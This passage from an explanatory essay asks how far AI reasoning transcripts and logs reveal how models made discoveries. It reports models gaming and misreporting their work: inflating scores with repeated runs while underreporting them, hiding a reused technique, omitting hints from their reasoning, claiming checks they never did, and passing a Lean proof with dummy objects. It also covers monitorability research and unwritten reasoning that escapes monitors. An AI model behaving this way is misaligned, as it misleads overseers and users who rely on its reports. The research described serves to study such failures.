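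Comparing a table with a results file doesn't require the agent's reasoning. As Zhang and colleagues put it, a reported number either matches the file or it doesn't. But the file has to be trustworthy. Zhang and colleagues gave their AI reviewers read-only access so that none could alter the evidence. The agent that wrote the paper shouldn't be able to edit the file afterwards either. K-Dense applies this rule to its log.

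### What the reasoning adds to the log

*OpenDiscoveryTrace* (Bansal and Balaji, 2026) publishes 558 records of AI agents working on 124 tasks in drug discovery, materials science, genomics and scientific literature analysis. For each step, the record includes the model's stated thought, any tool it called, the tool's output, any error and the model's stated confidence, so readers can examine actions and reasoning separately.

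Three leading models of early 2026 had similar success rates, between 84% and 89%, as judged by another AI model. But Claude Opus 4.6 made about 2.5 errors per run, compared with 0.08 for GPT-5.4. Bansal and Balaji argue that testing only final answers would have made the models look interchangeable.

This finding shows the value of an action log more than a reasoning transcript, because the software that ran the agents detected those errors, for example when a tool failed or a request timed out. Many of the errors also did no harm to the final answer. If an agent sends a gene's name to a chemical database, it gets nothing useful back and can try again. Knowing about such errors can help people improve the agent, but the similar success rates suggest that they didn't make Claude's answers much less reliable.

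Bansal and Balaji looked for mistakes in the reasoning by searching for phrases such as "mistake" and "let me correct". This method finds errors that the model flagged and tends to miss those it didn't, which are more dangerous to a reader. If a model relied on a false assumption from start to finish, the search would not detect it. Bansal and Balaji acknowledge that the search may undercount reasoning errors.

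They also trained simple programs to predict from a trace whether the run had succeeded, and these did no better than always guessing the most common outcome. The programs had only a few hundred runs to train on, and a human expert might well do better. Still, their failure is some evidence that a wrong answer doesn't always come with reasoning that looks wrong.

Where a model's provider doesn't allow publication of full traces, Bansal and Balaji propose releasing summaries that list the tool calls, errors and changes of phase without the verbatim reasoning. They say these summaries keep more than 90% of the analytical value. If that is even roughly right, most of the value comes from the record of what the model did. The "thoughts" in their traces are also unlikely to be the models' full reasoning, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold. A raw transcript of that reasoning would be longer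 than these notes, and may or may not be more useful.

Some failures are visible without either record. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents spent six days on each of two research questions from unpublished papers, and the original authors rejected both resulting papers. The agents' recurring problems included poor judgement about what was good enough to publish, which an expert can recognise from the finished paper. They were also bad at backing out of dead ends and drifted from their instructions. A log is much more useful for finding where these last two problems began.

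Probably the best example of something that only the reasoning could reveal comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each. Each model had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

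Both models nevertheless reported better results. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. In their write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some of the measurements, and Sol didn't mention them.

An action log would show the repeated runs, but not necessarily that anything was wrong with them, because careful researchers also repeat runs to see how much the results vary. The transcripts showed that both models recognised that the repeats would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was running them "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model partway through training). Owen and Bye are cautious about whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

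The remark makes a reader less willing to trust the rest of Fable 5's write-up, but Epoch AI didn't need it to correct the score. It had to exclude the gains from the repeated runs whatever the model had been thinking, because luck inflates the score either way. It would also be risky to treat a transcript without such a remark as proof that nothing was wrong, since a model's stated reasoning may leave out what influenced it.

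Both write-ups also barely acknowledged earlier work, even where the reasoning in the transcripts showed that the models had based their methods on it. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the human technique, scored higher than either model by partly reimplementing that technique, but didn't mention this in its write-up. However, Astra had searched the code it was given for "SDPO", the technique's abbreviation. Search commands belong in the action log, so an auditor could have found that clue without reading any of Astra's reasoning.

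## Does the transcript show how the model really reached its answer?

Epoch AI had good reason to take Fable 5's remark about fishing for better checkpoints seriously, because it matched what the model was doing at the time. Most remarks in a transcript can't be confirmed by outside evidence like this. If Ana Ruiz's agent wrote that it was trying a construction because it resembled a network from the 1970s, she could confirm the resemblance but not that it was the agent's reason.

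Faithfulness, the degree to which a reasoning transcript reflects what actually produced the model's answer, is separate from correctness. Ruiz's agent miscounted some links and then corrected the count. That passage could be completely faithful, since the mistake happened and affected the next step. But if a model remembered an answer from its training data and then wrote out a correct derivation, the transcript would give a historian the wrong idea of where the answer came from.

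A model chooses each token by passing the earlier text through many layers of arithmetic. The intermediate results, called activations, can carry information that never appears in the words, so the transcript can differ from the computation. The transcript is still a working part of that computation, much like the figures someone jots down during long division.

Nobody has a complete account of a large model's internal process to compare with its transcript, so researchers look for behaviour that the transcript can't explain.

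### Planting a hint

The best-known test is to plant a hint. A researcher gives a model a multiple-choice question, and it answers B. She asks again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the remark probably caused the switch, because nothing else in the question changed. She then checks whether the transcript mentions the professor. Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023. Lanham and colleagues ran a different test that year, in which they cut short or corrupted the reasoning to see whether the answer changed.

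In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, six kinds of hint. Some were innocent, such as a professor's opinion. Others offered information that the model arguably shouldn't use, such as the answer key in a grading program's code. When the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it in its transcript 25% of the time on average, and R1 did so 39% of the time.

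The models mentioned hints less often on the harder of two question sets, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to learn from transcripts of research. Claude's unfaithful transcripts were also longer on average than its faithful ones, so length and apparent thoroughness are poor signs of a complete account.

Chen and colleagues also trained a model on tasks where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The model learned to do this almost every time, but in most of the test environments it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases.

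These rates come from early 2025 and don't measure how often a current model leaves out something important while proving a theorem. But they do show that readers can't infer much when a transcript doesn't mention something. If Ruiz's agent had opened a paper containing the crucial idea, its reasoning might not have mentioned the paper, but the action log would at least have recorded that the agent opened it.

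### Asking the question backwards

Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning in response to ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where exactly one answer in each pair should be yes, and asked each question ten times.

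Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that one place can't meaningfully be south of another on a different continent, and wrongly answered no. In a larger sample, it answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200 and to the second 126 times out of 200.

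Either argument might look reasonable to someone who read only one transcript. Together they suggest that the model leaned towards "no" and found an argument to fit. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model was much more accurate on one question than on the other and its error matched a general lean towards yes or no on similar questions.

By this standard, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, a small model without separate reasoning, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning allowance. Claude did slightly worse with a much longer allowance, partly because it invented reasons for an answer instead of declining questions it lacked the information to answer.

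In some of these cases, rewording the question may have changed which facts the model recalled, and the transcript might accurately show it reasoning from the wrong ones. But in about 18% of a typical model's unfaithful pairs, the argument changed with no such inconsistency in the facts. The researchers also found that the model's activations partly encoded the lean towards yes or no before it had written any reasoning.

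The low rates for reasoning models are encouraging, but the test detects only one kind of unfaithfulness. A model that answers both versions correctly could still have relied on something it didn't write down, so Arcuschin and colleagues describe consistent behaviour as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

### Shortcuts in competition mathematics

The same paper has the closest evidence on proofs. It tested three reasoning models and three ordinary models from the same developers on 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students. It used only problems whose answers were hard to guess.

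The researchers excluded every wrong answer because they wanted to find misleading reasoning rather than failed attempts. An AI judge then identified the steps each argument depended on and answered eight questions about each step, including whether it was clearly illogical and whether the model had admitted this. People reviewed the responses the judge flagged.

One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation

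2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ

has a solution in positive whole numbers a, b and c. The answer is n = 1 only. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its separate reasoning switched off, found that n = 1 works. It tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" it had found no solutions for any n from 2 upwards.

The response contains no such examination. Claude had the right answer but not the argument needed to prove it, which must cover every case. If n is 3 or more, a, b and c must all be even, so halving them gives a smaller solution. If n is 2, they must all be multiples of 3, so dividing them by 3 does the same. In either case one could repeat the step forever, which is impossible with positive whole numbers.

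Shortcuts of this kind were about 17 percentage points less common among the reasoning models. The shortcuts recurred too often to be random slips. When the researchers reran problems that had produced a confirmed shortcut, another appeared 65% of the time, compared with about 19% overall. The strongest models also tended to recognise the step as illogical when asked about it in a separate conversation.

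Some of these transcripts may be faithful. Claude may really have tried one case, guessed and moved on, as the text shows apart from its claim of careful examination. A model that recognises a bad step later may also not have known it was bad when writing it. But the claim of careful examination is false, and a hurried reader might well believe it.

In a Lean proof, such a gap would do little harm, because the kernel would reject it. The greater risk is that a transcript misreports the approaches the model abandoned, since Lean never checks those. A model might try one small case and then write that it had carefully ruled out the approach. A mathematician who trusted that remark could avoid an idea that would have worked, and so lose the main benefit of having a record of failures.

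### Does hard work have to appear on the page?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that hint experiments make transcripts seem less informative than they are. When a hint supplies a professor's answer, the model can copy it without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. When METR tested hints that the model could use only by working something out, the transcripts almost always showed the model using them.

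There is strong reason to expect the main steps of a difficult discovery to appear in the transcript. OpenAI's model couldn't plausibly have worked out the whole unit distance disproof before writing its hundreds of pages, so it must have used some of them to find the disproof. The argument is weaker for small influences, such as a half-remembered paper or a preference for counterexamples, because these can affect a choice without any written calculation.

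Safety researchers also find transcripts useful, despite their faults, for catching models that misbehave. They call a model monitorable if this works well. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading the reasoning can be far more effective than looking only at a model's actions and outputs. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called the method imperfect but promising and warned that it might be fragile.

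Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, reports similar experience from real incidents, in which models that hacked other companies left a great deal of evidence in their reasoning and logs. He still advises treating the transcripts of a possibly hostile model as untrusted. A scientific archive will usually face a less serious problem, since an agent looking for a network has no obvious reason to mislead its readers, though it can still leave things out.

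### How much models can do without writing

METR's argument depends on what a model can't do without writing out its reasoning, and that has changed quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

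One of those properties is that the model needs to write out its working at all. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that without any written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, and that the limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

Forty minutes is short compared with the time a research problem takes, so most of the structure of a long proof should still appear in the text. But a model like Astra might write "this case is easy" about a lemma that would take a good student most of an hour. The transcript would show when the lemma appeared but not how the model found it. Readers trying to learn from the transcript would probably find the most working missing where the model was most capable.

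OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, looks for the causes. It measures how well models reason without writing and how well they can control what they write when told to. Models improve at unwritten reasoning as they get better at predicting ordinary text, the main aim of the first stage of training. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve it. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

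Developers can't easily avoid this problem while making better models, which is awkward for archivists. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) wants all the leading labs to publish how much their models can do without writing out their reasoning. It would also make sense to attach that figure to an archived transcript, so that readers have at least a rough idea of how large a step the model could have taken without writing it down.

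The evidence on how well models can control their reasoning is more mixed. In an earlier study, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at shaping their reasoning on request, and that more training after the first stage made them worse. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, can make them better at it. According to 凤凰网科技, the AISI tests also found recent models better at leaving out specified content, but they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. That difficulty is some reassurance about very long transcripts, as long as publishing them doesn't lead developers to train models to write for an audience.

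Training might also make transcripts more informative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward a model for writing reasoning that makes a reader less uncertain about what the model will output. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and it helped in every case.

A reward of this kind doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because a rationalisation can predict a model's answer as well as its real reasoning can. Similarly, a lawyer's brief predicts which side she will take but doesn't explain why she took the case. However, Bakker and Anwar found that the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer in models whose transcripts had not been degraded first, so the method may do more than produce better rationalisations.

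### Odd language and tidy summaries

Even a faithful transcript may be hard to read. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, by rewarding mainly correct answers, the model began to mix languages and its reasoning became hard to follow. DeepSeek addressed this in R1 partly by adding a reward for keeping to one language, and found that it slightly reduced performance. The reward made transcripts easier to read, but it also influenced the text for reasons unrelated to solving the problem.

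Models can also compress their reasoning into fragments or private shorthand. One of the three models that Bakker and Anwar repaired had become harder to monitor in this way. A strange phrase can still be faithful, just as a mathematician's scribbles can be useful to her even if nobody else understands them. But a later reader has to interpret the text before using it as evidence, and may need several other transcripts from the same model to work out what a phrase means.

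Summaries avoid this difficulty by replacing the original wording, but they can introduce new errors. A fair-minded summariser might describe Claude's answer to the Putnam problem like this: "The model found a solution for n = 1, then examined the constraints and ruled out larger values." That follows the text closely, but it leaves out the single failed test that would have alerted a reader to the missing argument.

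A summariser with access to the outcome of the search may also drop hesitations and abandoned ideas, as the editor of OpenAI's May transcript could have done. Developers could measure how much their summaries lose by running the hint test and counting how many of the transcripts that mention the hint have summaries that mention it too. Any loss would add to what the transcripts already leave out. If transcripts mention a hint 39% of the time, as R1's did, and summaries preserve a hypothetical 80% of those mentions, readers of the summaries would learn about the hint in only about 31% of cases. Outsiders can't run this test on most leading models because they don't have the original transcripts. A developer that publishes only summaries, as OpenAI did in October, could publish the test result with them.

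### Readers who infer the wrong story

People can also misread a complete transcript in plain English. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell which earlier sentence caused a later one. The researchers took reasoning by DeepSeek R1 and Qwen-3 on 15 easy school mathematics problems. For each sentence studied, they deleted earlier sentences one at a time and had the model continue from the altered text. If the model wrote something with a different meaning, the deleted sentence had influenced what came next.

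They then gave 80 people with university degrees 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier ones, exactly one of which had affected the target. The participants saw how the target would begin without that earlier sentence. The best performers earned a bonus.

The average score was 29%, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. People with a technical education or experience with AI did no better, and neither did those who took longer. Pooling the answers helped only a little, with the most popular choice being right on about 40% of questions.

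In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters," and the right answer was the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began with a plan for what to find first. Many readers would instead choose the earlier sentence that stated the length of a sprint.

The example also shows why the result may not apply directly to scientific discoveries. The length of a sprint was still in the original question, so the model could recover it after the deletion. Removing "let me break this down" changed the order of the model's writing, but probably not its method or answer. A historian is less interested in what prompted a particular sentence than in which idea made the solution possible. Levy and colleagues also deleted only one sentence at a time, so they could miss information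 that the model had written twice.

Scores also differed between the two models, at about 38% for R1 and 21% for Qwen-3, so some transcripts may be easier to interpret than others. Still, the study is a good reason to be cautious about the mathematicians' reading of OpenAI's edited reasoning. Victor Wang thought the text showed the influence of earlier papers on towers of number fields. He knows far more about number theory than Levy's participants, and the text does resemble those papers mathematically. But expertise in a subject may not help much in judging what caused a model to write a particular line, and Wang read only an abridged text.

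### People misreport their reasoning too

Psychologists have found similar problems in people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe the causes of their own judgements and, when asked for a reason, give one that seems plausible. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right more than three times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason.

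Nisbett and Wilson also discussed an older experiment by Norman Maier that closely resembles the hint test. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. When people got stuck, Maier walked past and casually set one cord swinging. Many then tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it, usually within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third said the swinging cord had helped them.

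If historians can use a scientist's memoir despite such findings, they can use a transcript too. The transcript may even be the better source. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people's reports are more trustworthy when they think aloud during a task than when they explain themselves afterwards, though nobody has shown that the same is true of models.

The comparison shouldn't reassure readers too much. A historian who doubts a scientist's story can check it against her letters, her colleagues' memories and what is known about how people think. Historians have much less experience of how models go wrong. A model's reasons also look unusually easy to check because they run to thousands of words of fluent prose, so readers may give them more weight than they would give a memoir.

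### Could records of internal activity serve instead?

Since the text is only part of the computation, an archive might also record the rest. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, and some of their tools translate activations into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, a tool that lists concepts a model represents in its middle layers. In their tests, the new version was more reliable than earlier ones at detecting intermediate quantities that the model used in its reasoning. If Ruiz's agent relied on the 1970s network without mentioning it, such a tool might reveal that.

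Ayonrinde and Lindsey ask readers to treat the work as preliminary, and a list of concepts falls far short of explaining why a model chose one construction over another. Researchers are not close to a complete explanation. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how neural networks work and now gives more attention to safety research that can help within about 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

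Even so, Anthropic's reasons for the change make internal records more attractive. Lindsey writes that more of the models' thinking now does not appear in the text, and that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Investigations of misbehaviour also often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Historians of an AI-made discovery would want to know much the same thing, though less urgently.

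Saving the activations would take a lot of space. A model with 80 layers and 8,000 activations per layer would produce 640,000 numbers for every token, or about 1.3 megabytes. A transcript of 50,000 tokens would fit in a small text file, but its activations would fill about 64 gigabytes. At 20 million tokens, the top of the range Leech and colleagues estimated for an average October result, the activations would fill more than 25 terabytes.

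Researchers usually don't need to save the model's activations, because anyone who has the exact text and the exact model can run the text through the model again and recover nearly the same activations. This is a good reason to keep raw transcripts, including ones that nobody can interpret today, since better tools could later extract more from them. Rerunning a summary wouldn't recover the activations, because the summary isn't the text that the model processed. Nobody can rerun a transcript if the developer has deleted the model, and only the developer could do it for a closed model.

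Internal records would also need interpretation, and the tools that turn them into readable descriptions can be wrong. For now, these records are better for testing particular claims in a transcript than for replacing it. For example, a researcher who suspected that the 1970s network influenced Ruiz's agent earlier than the text suggests could look for signs of the network in the activations a few thousand words before its first mention.

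### What an unfaithful transcript can still prove

Readers can answer some questions about a discovery from a transcript even if it doesn't faithfully show how the model reasoned. If Ruiz had a raw transcript and could show it was genuine, it would prove which words appeared and in what order. The 1970s network comes up before the first attempt to join two copies of it, so the model already had the network available when it made that attempt. If Ruiz wrote in her paper that the agent had suspected a counterexample from the start, the 20,000 words of attempted proof would be strong evidence against that claim.

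Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is often more useful for discounting an unreliable answer than for certifying a correct one. A reader who finds that an argument rests on one failed example has grounds to doubt the result, even if the model had a better reason that it didn't write down.

The same asymmetry applies to sources. If the model names a paper, it had some information about that paper, though it may have misremembered its contents. But it may also have absorbed ideas in training from papers it never names, so the transcript can't prove that an idea was original to the model, even if the passage looks spontaneous.

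The transcript also can't prove that Ruiz's suggestion about joining two networks was necessary. The agent took up the idea after her message, and may even have written that the message prompted it, but it might have come up with the same idea ten minutes later without her. To find out, she would have to run the agent many times with and without the message and compare how often it found a counterexample.

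## Can others repeat a discovery or learn the method from its transcript?

Repeating Ana Ruiz's work could mean any of three things. A **replay** reproduces the same run word for word, including the miscount and the 211 fruitless searches. **Regeneration** gives the problem to a model afresh, and succeeds if the new run also finds a counterexample, even a different one. **Confirmation** establishes the result by other means, such as by checking the 34-point network with a separately written program.

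Researchers can confirm the discovery with only the network, but they need the problem, the prompts and a capable model to regenerate it. They need the complete run record only to replay the run, and replay usually fails even with that record.

### Why the same prompt leads to a different run

A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities, so two runs of the same prompt soon diverge. In principle, Ruiz could prevent this by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, or by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token.

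On most commercial services, neither is enough. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the problem to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding drops the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

AI companies process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Ruiz's transcript could therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at the time. When Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero, it got 80 different replies. After it rewrote the code so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 replies were identical.

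A tiny rounding difference can change the rest of a transcript when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model assigned "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the model wrote a different word and continued from there.

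Yuan and colleagues tested four models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, with random sampling turned off. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations, and response length typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. More precise arithmetic, with 32 bits per number instead of 16, removed nearly all of this variation but uses more memory. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that deterministic methods generally run more slowly, so companies have a commercial reason not to use them.

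### What open weights would change

Replay is much more realistic if a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, are public. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for software that runs such models. In 50 trials, this mode produced the same output every time, whereas the normal mode produced several different outputs.

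Even with Thinking Machines Lab's fix, replaying a run on a different chip or software version may produce different output. *Stochastic CHAOS* lists drivers and library updates as other possible causes. A run record meant for replay should therefore include the chip, drivers, and software and library versions, as well as the model and seed. For an agent, it should also include every web page and program output the agent read, since a page may change before someone repeats the run.

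A successful replay would be good evidence that Ruiz's transcript was genuine. If a stranger fed in the same inputs and got the same 40,000 words, Ruiz could hardly have edited them. But the replay wouldn't show that her result was right, and she could still have tried 100 seeds and archived the best run.

For a closed model, only the developer can attempt a replay, and only while it keeps the model. Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* describes testing several older models to find out which had first been able to solve a problem about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. Epoch AI couldn't test Gemini 3 Pro because it was no longer available. The internal models behind OpenAI's mathematical results were never available to outsiders. Barnes prefers open-weight models for research that others should be able to reconstruct, but a mathematician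 who followed this advice would have to do without many of the strongest models.

### Getting the result again

AI models can often reproduce a discovery, and this doesn't seem to require the original reasoning. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got the first solution to the hypergraph problem from GPT-5.4 Pro, and Epoch AI published their full conversation with the model. Epoch AI then gave the problem to other models, four times each. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each solved it twice, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved it once. Epoch AI didn't check whether these models could also write a general proof.

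Will Brian, the mathematician who posed the problem, confirmed the original solution. *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* adds a second kind of confirmation, a formal version of the solution. Neither check required rerunning the model.

*Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) reports a higher success rate. The conjecture says that if someone adds every pair of numbers in a finite set of real numbers, and also multiplies every pair, at least one of the two lists of results will contain nearly as many different numbers as possible. The model produced a correct disproof in seven of eight independent trials. In the eighth, its argument was incomplete, and the model didn't present it as finished. Eight trials still leave a lot of uncertainty, because a model with a true success rate of 60% would do at least this well about 11% of the time.

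Another team nearly reproduced the unit distance disproof with a different company's model. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system in which many agents explore a problem over repeated rounds. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, the system found the central structure of OpenAI's proof after 15 rounds and wrote a 22-page draft. This is good evidence that the idea wasn't unique to one internal model. But the team already knew that a disproof existed, which is a considerable advantage because most experts had believed the conjecture.

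An attempt to confirm a result can also go wrong. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports a failed attempt to translate the unit distance disproof into Lean. Lean's mathematical library lacked most of the number theory that the proof needed, and the system's rules did not allow the AI to assume it. The AI instead defined a dummy object, called it a number field and filled in the key step with placeholder values. The file passed the automatic checks but proved nothing about actual number fields. The run later stalled because the geometry needed them.

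### One success out of how many?

A published transcript usually comes from a run that worked. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem each time it tries, and a company runs it 50 times. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

or about 64%. The company can then publish an impressive transcript from a model that nearly always fails. Nothing in the text need distinguish it from the transcript of a model that succeeds nine times in ten.

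Someone who tried to regenerate the result with four runs of the same model would have about a 92% chance of failing every time, and she might wrongly suspect that the company had secretly helped the model. If the company had reported one success in 50 runs, she would have known what to expect. OpenAI's internal model solved the unit distance problem about half the time at the largest budget, so four such runs would have about a 94% chance of producing at least one proof.

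A success rate across many problems doesn't show how often repeated runs would solve any one of them. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported in early 2026 that a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems showed success rates of 1% to 2%. The model may have no real chance on most of these problems, so that rate doesn't mean 50 more runs would probably solve any given one. OpenAI's October figure of about 4,000 problems tried also counts different problems, not repeated runs on one.

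Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". They report both the number solved and the number tried for a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, which attempted to prove or disprove 68 open conjectures in Lean. The model made one standard attempt at each conjecture, then further attempts at most of them with varying budgets and settings.

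| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Distinct arguments | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring infinite networks (no. 74) | 6 of 6 | 3 | $47 to $271 |
| Prime factors of sums (no. 126) | 4 of 4 | 3 | $154 to $249 |
| Sets with distinct sums (no. 1) | 2 of 4 | 1 | $405 and $1,384 |
| Trees inside networks (no. 548) | 1 of 3 | 1 | $363 |
| Networks that avoid a pattern (no. 571) | 1 of 3 | 1 | $617 |
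| 56 others | 0 of 172 | None | None |

The counts of distinct arguments are provisional, because Adamczewski and Bloom had looked at the proofs only briefly. Even so, one transcript may not be enough to learn "the model's method". A reader with a single transcript for the colouring problem would see only one of the three arguments. She might also misjudge how hard the problem was, since the most expensive success cost nearly six times as much as the cheapest.

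The text of a failed attempt may not show how close it came either. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) gave a model randomly chosen conjectures and up to three passes at each. Neither the length of an unsuccessful response nor the number of theorems and lemmas in it predicted whether the next pass would succeed. Responses to conjectures that stayed unresolved were typically at least as long as the others. These were the model's written answers, and its private reasoning might contain better clues.

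A table of successful and failed attempts would be more useful for judging reliability than another transcript of a success, and much shorter. Such records are easy to lose, however. Epoch AI stopped displaying failed AI attempts on its website in June 2026, according to its *Open Problems*, but continued to report solutions and notable partial progress.

### Woit's case for publishing the method

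In *A Modest Proposal*, Peter Woit wants mathematicians to describe their methods as experimental scientists do, in enough detail for others to adopt and improve them. He thinks this would also help to settle priority and decide what is publishable. He isn't asking for others to repeat the work, and he accepts that mathematicians have traditionally checked proofs instead.

The prompt log and a description of the system would help others repeat a discovery or learn the method more than the reasoning transcript would. Barnes argues that newcomers can learn from published logs which styles of prompt produce working code. But readers can learn very little from some logs. One of Woit's readers, James Cooper, wrote that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been told that OpenAI's model received only the statement of the Navier–Stokes problem. Woit put the cost of that effort at more than $10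 million. If the method was mostly a strong model and a huge budget, most mathematicians couldn't use it even if OpenAI documented it perfectly.

The way a system organises its work may be easier to pass on. *Stellar Colosseum* describes how its agents carried partial results, objections and failed attempts from one round to the next and used them to choose new directions. Another team could copy that design with a different model. A full transcript would show the design in operation, but a few pages of description would probably be enough to build it.

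Woit's critics replied that mathematicians don't demand this from one another. Andrew made the strong point that a computer-checked proof is already more reproducible than most mathematics, and this applies equally to Ruiz's network. Michael Bussmann went further, observing that even experimental papers seldom contain enough detail for outsiders to repeat the work. He argued that mathematicians would accept a complete, rigorous proof from a human author who said the idea had come in the shower, and asked why they should demand more from a language model.

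This is a convincing argument about whether to accept a proof, but a weaker one about learning. Bussmann himself expected people to love discussing a human author's ideas with her at workshops and by email. She can answer their questions for years, and her students can watch her work. Nobody outside the company can question an unreleased model, so mathematicians have more reason to want a written account. Woit's proposal is easier to defend as a way to learn from the models than as a test of their proofs.

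Bussmann's comparison with particle physics also suggests a practical compromise. Physicists publish the full details of a detector in separate technical papers, which later papers can cite instead of repeating them. OpenAI could have published one thorough description of the system behind its October results and cited it in all 722 manuscripts, adding to each the prompts and anything unusual about that run.

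A short list of hints may be even more useful to a reader who wants to understand one proof. The hints that Gowers wanted to count in the companion paper by Alon and colleagues would give a student the main ideas in order, without hundreds of pages of attempts. Somebody would have to write the list, but a transcript could help that person find where the crucial idea appeared.

### What recorded dead ends are worth

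Papers rarely list failed approaches, so the next team may waste time repeating them. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the cost of failure from 24,008 runs in which AI agents worked on machine learning research tasks. Failed runs accounted for about 90% of the money spent.

Some researchers propose replacing the conventional paper with a package called an Agent-Native Research Artifact, or ARA. It contains the claims and the reasoning behind them, the code with its settings, the raw results, and a branching map of the approaches tried, including dead ends. The researchers built ARAs for 23 machine learning papers and seven research tasks, then compared AI agents given an ARA with agents given an ordinary paper and any accompanying code.

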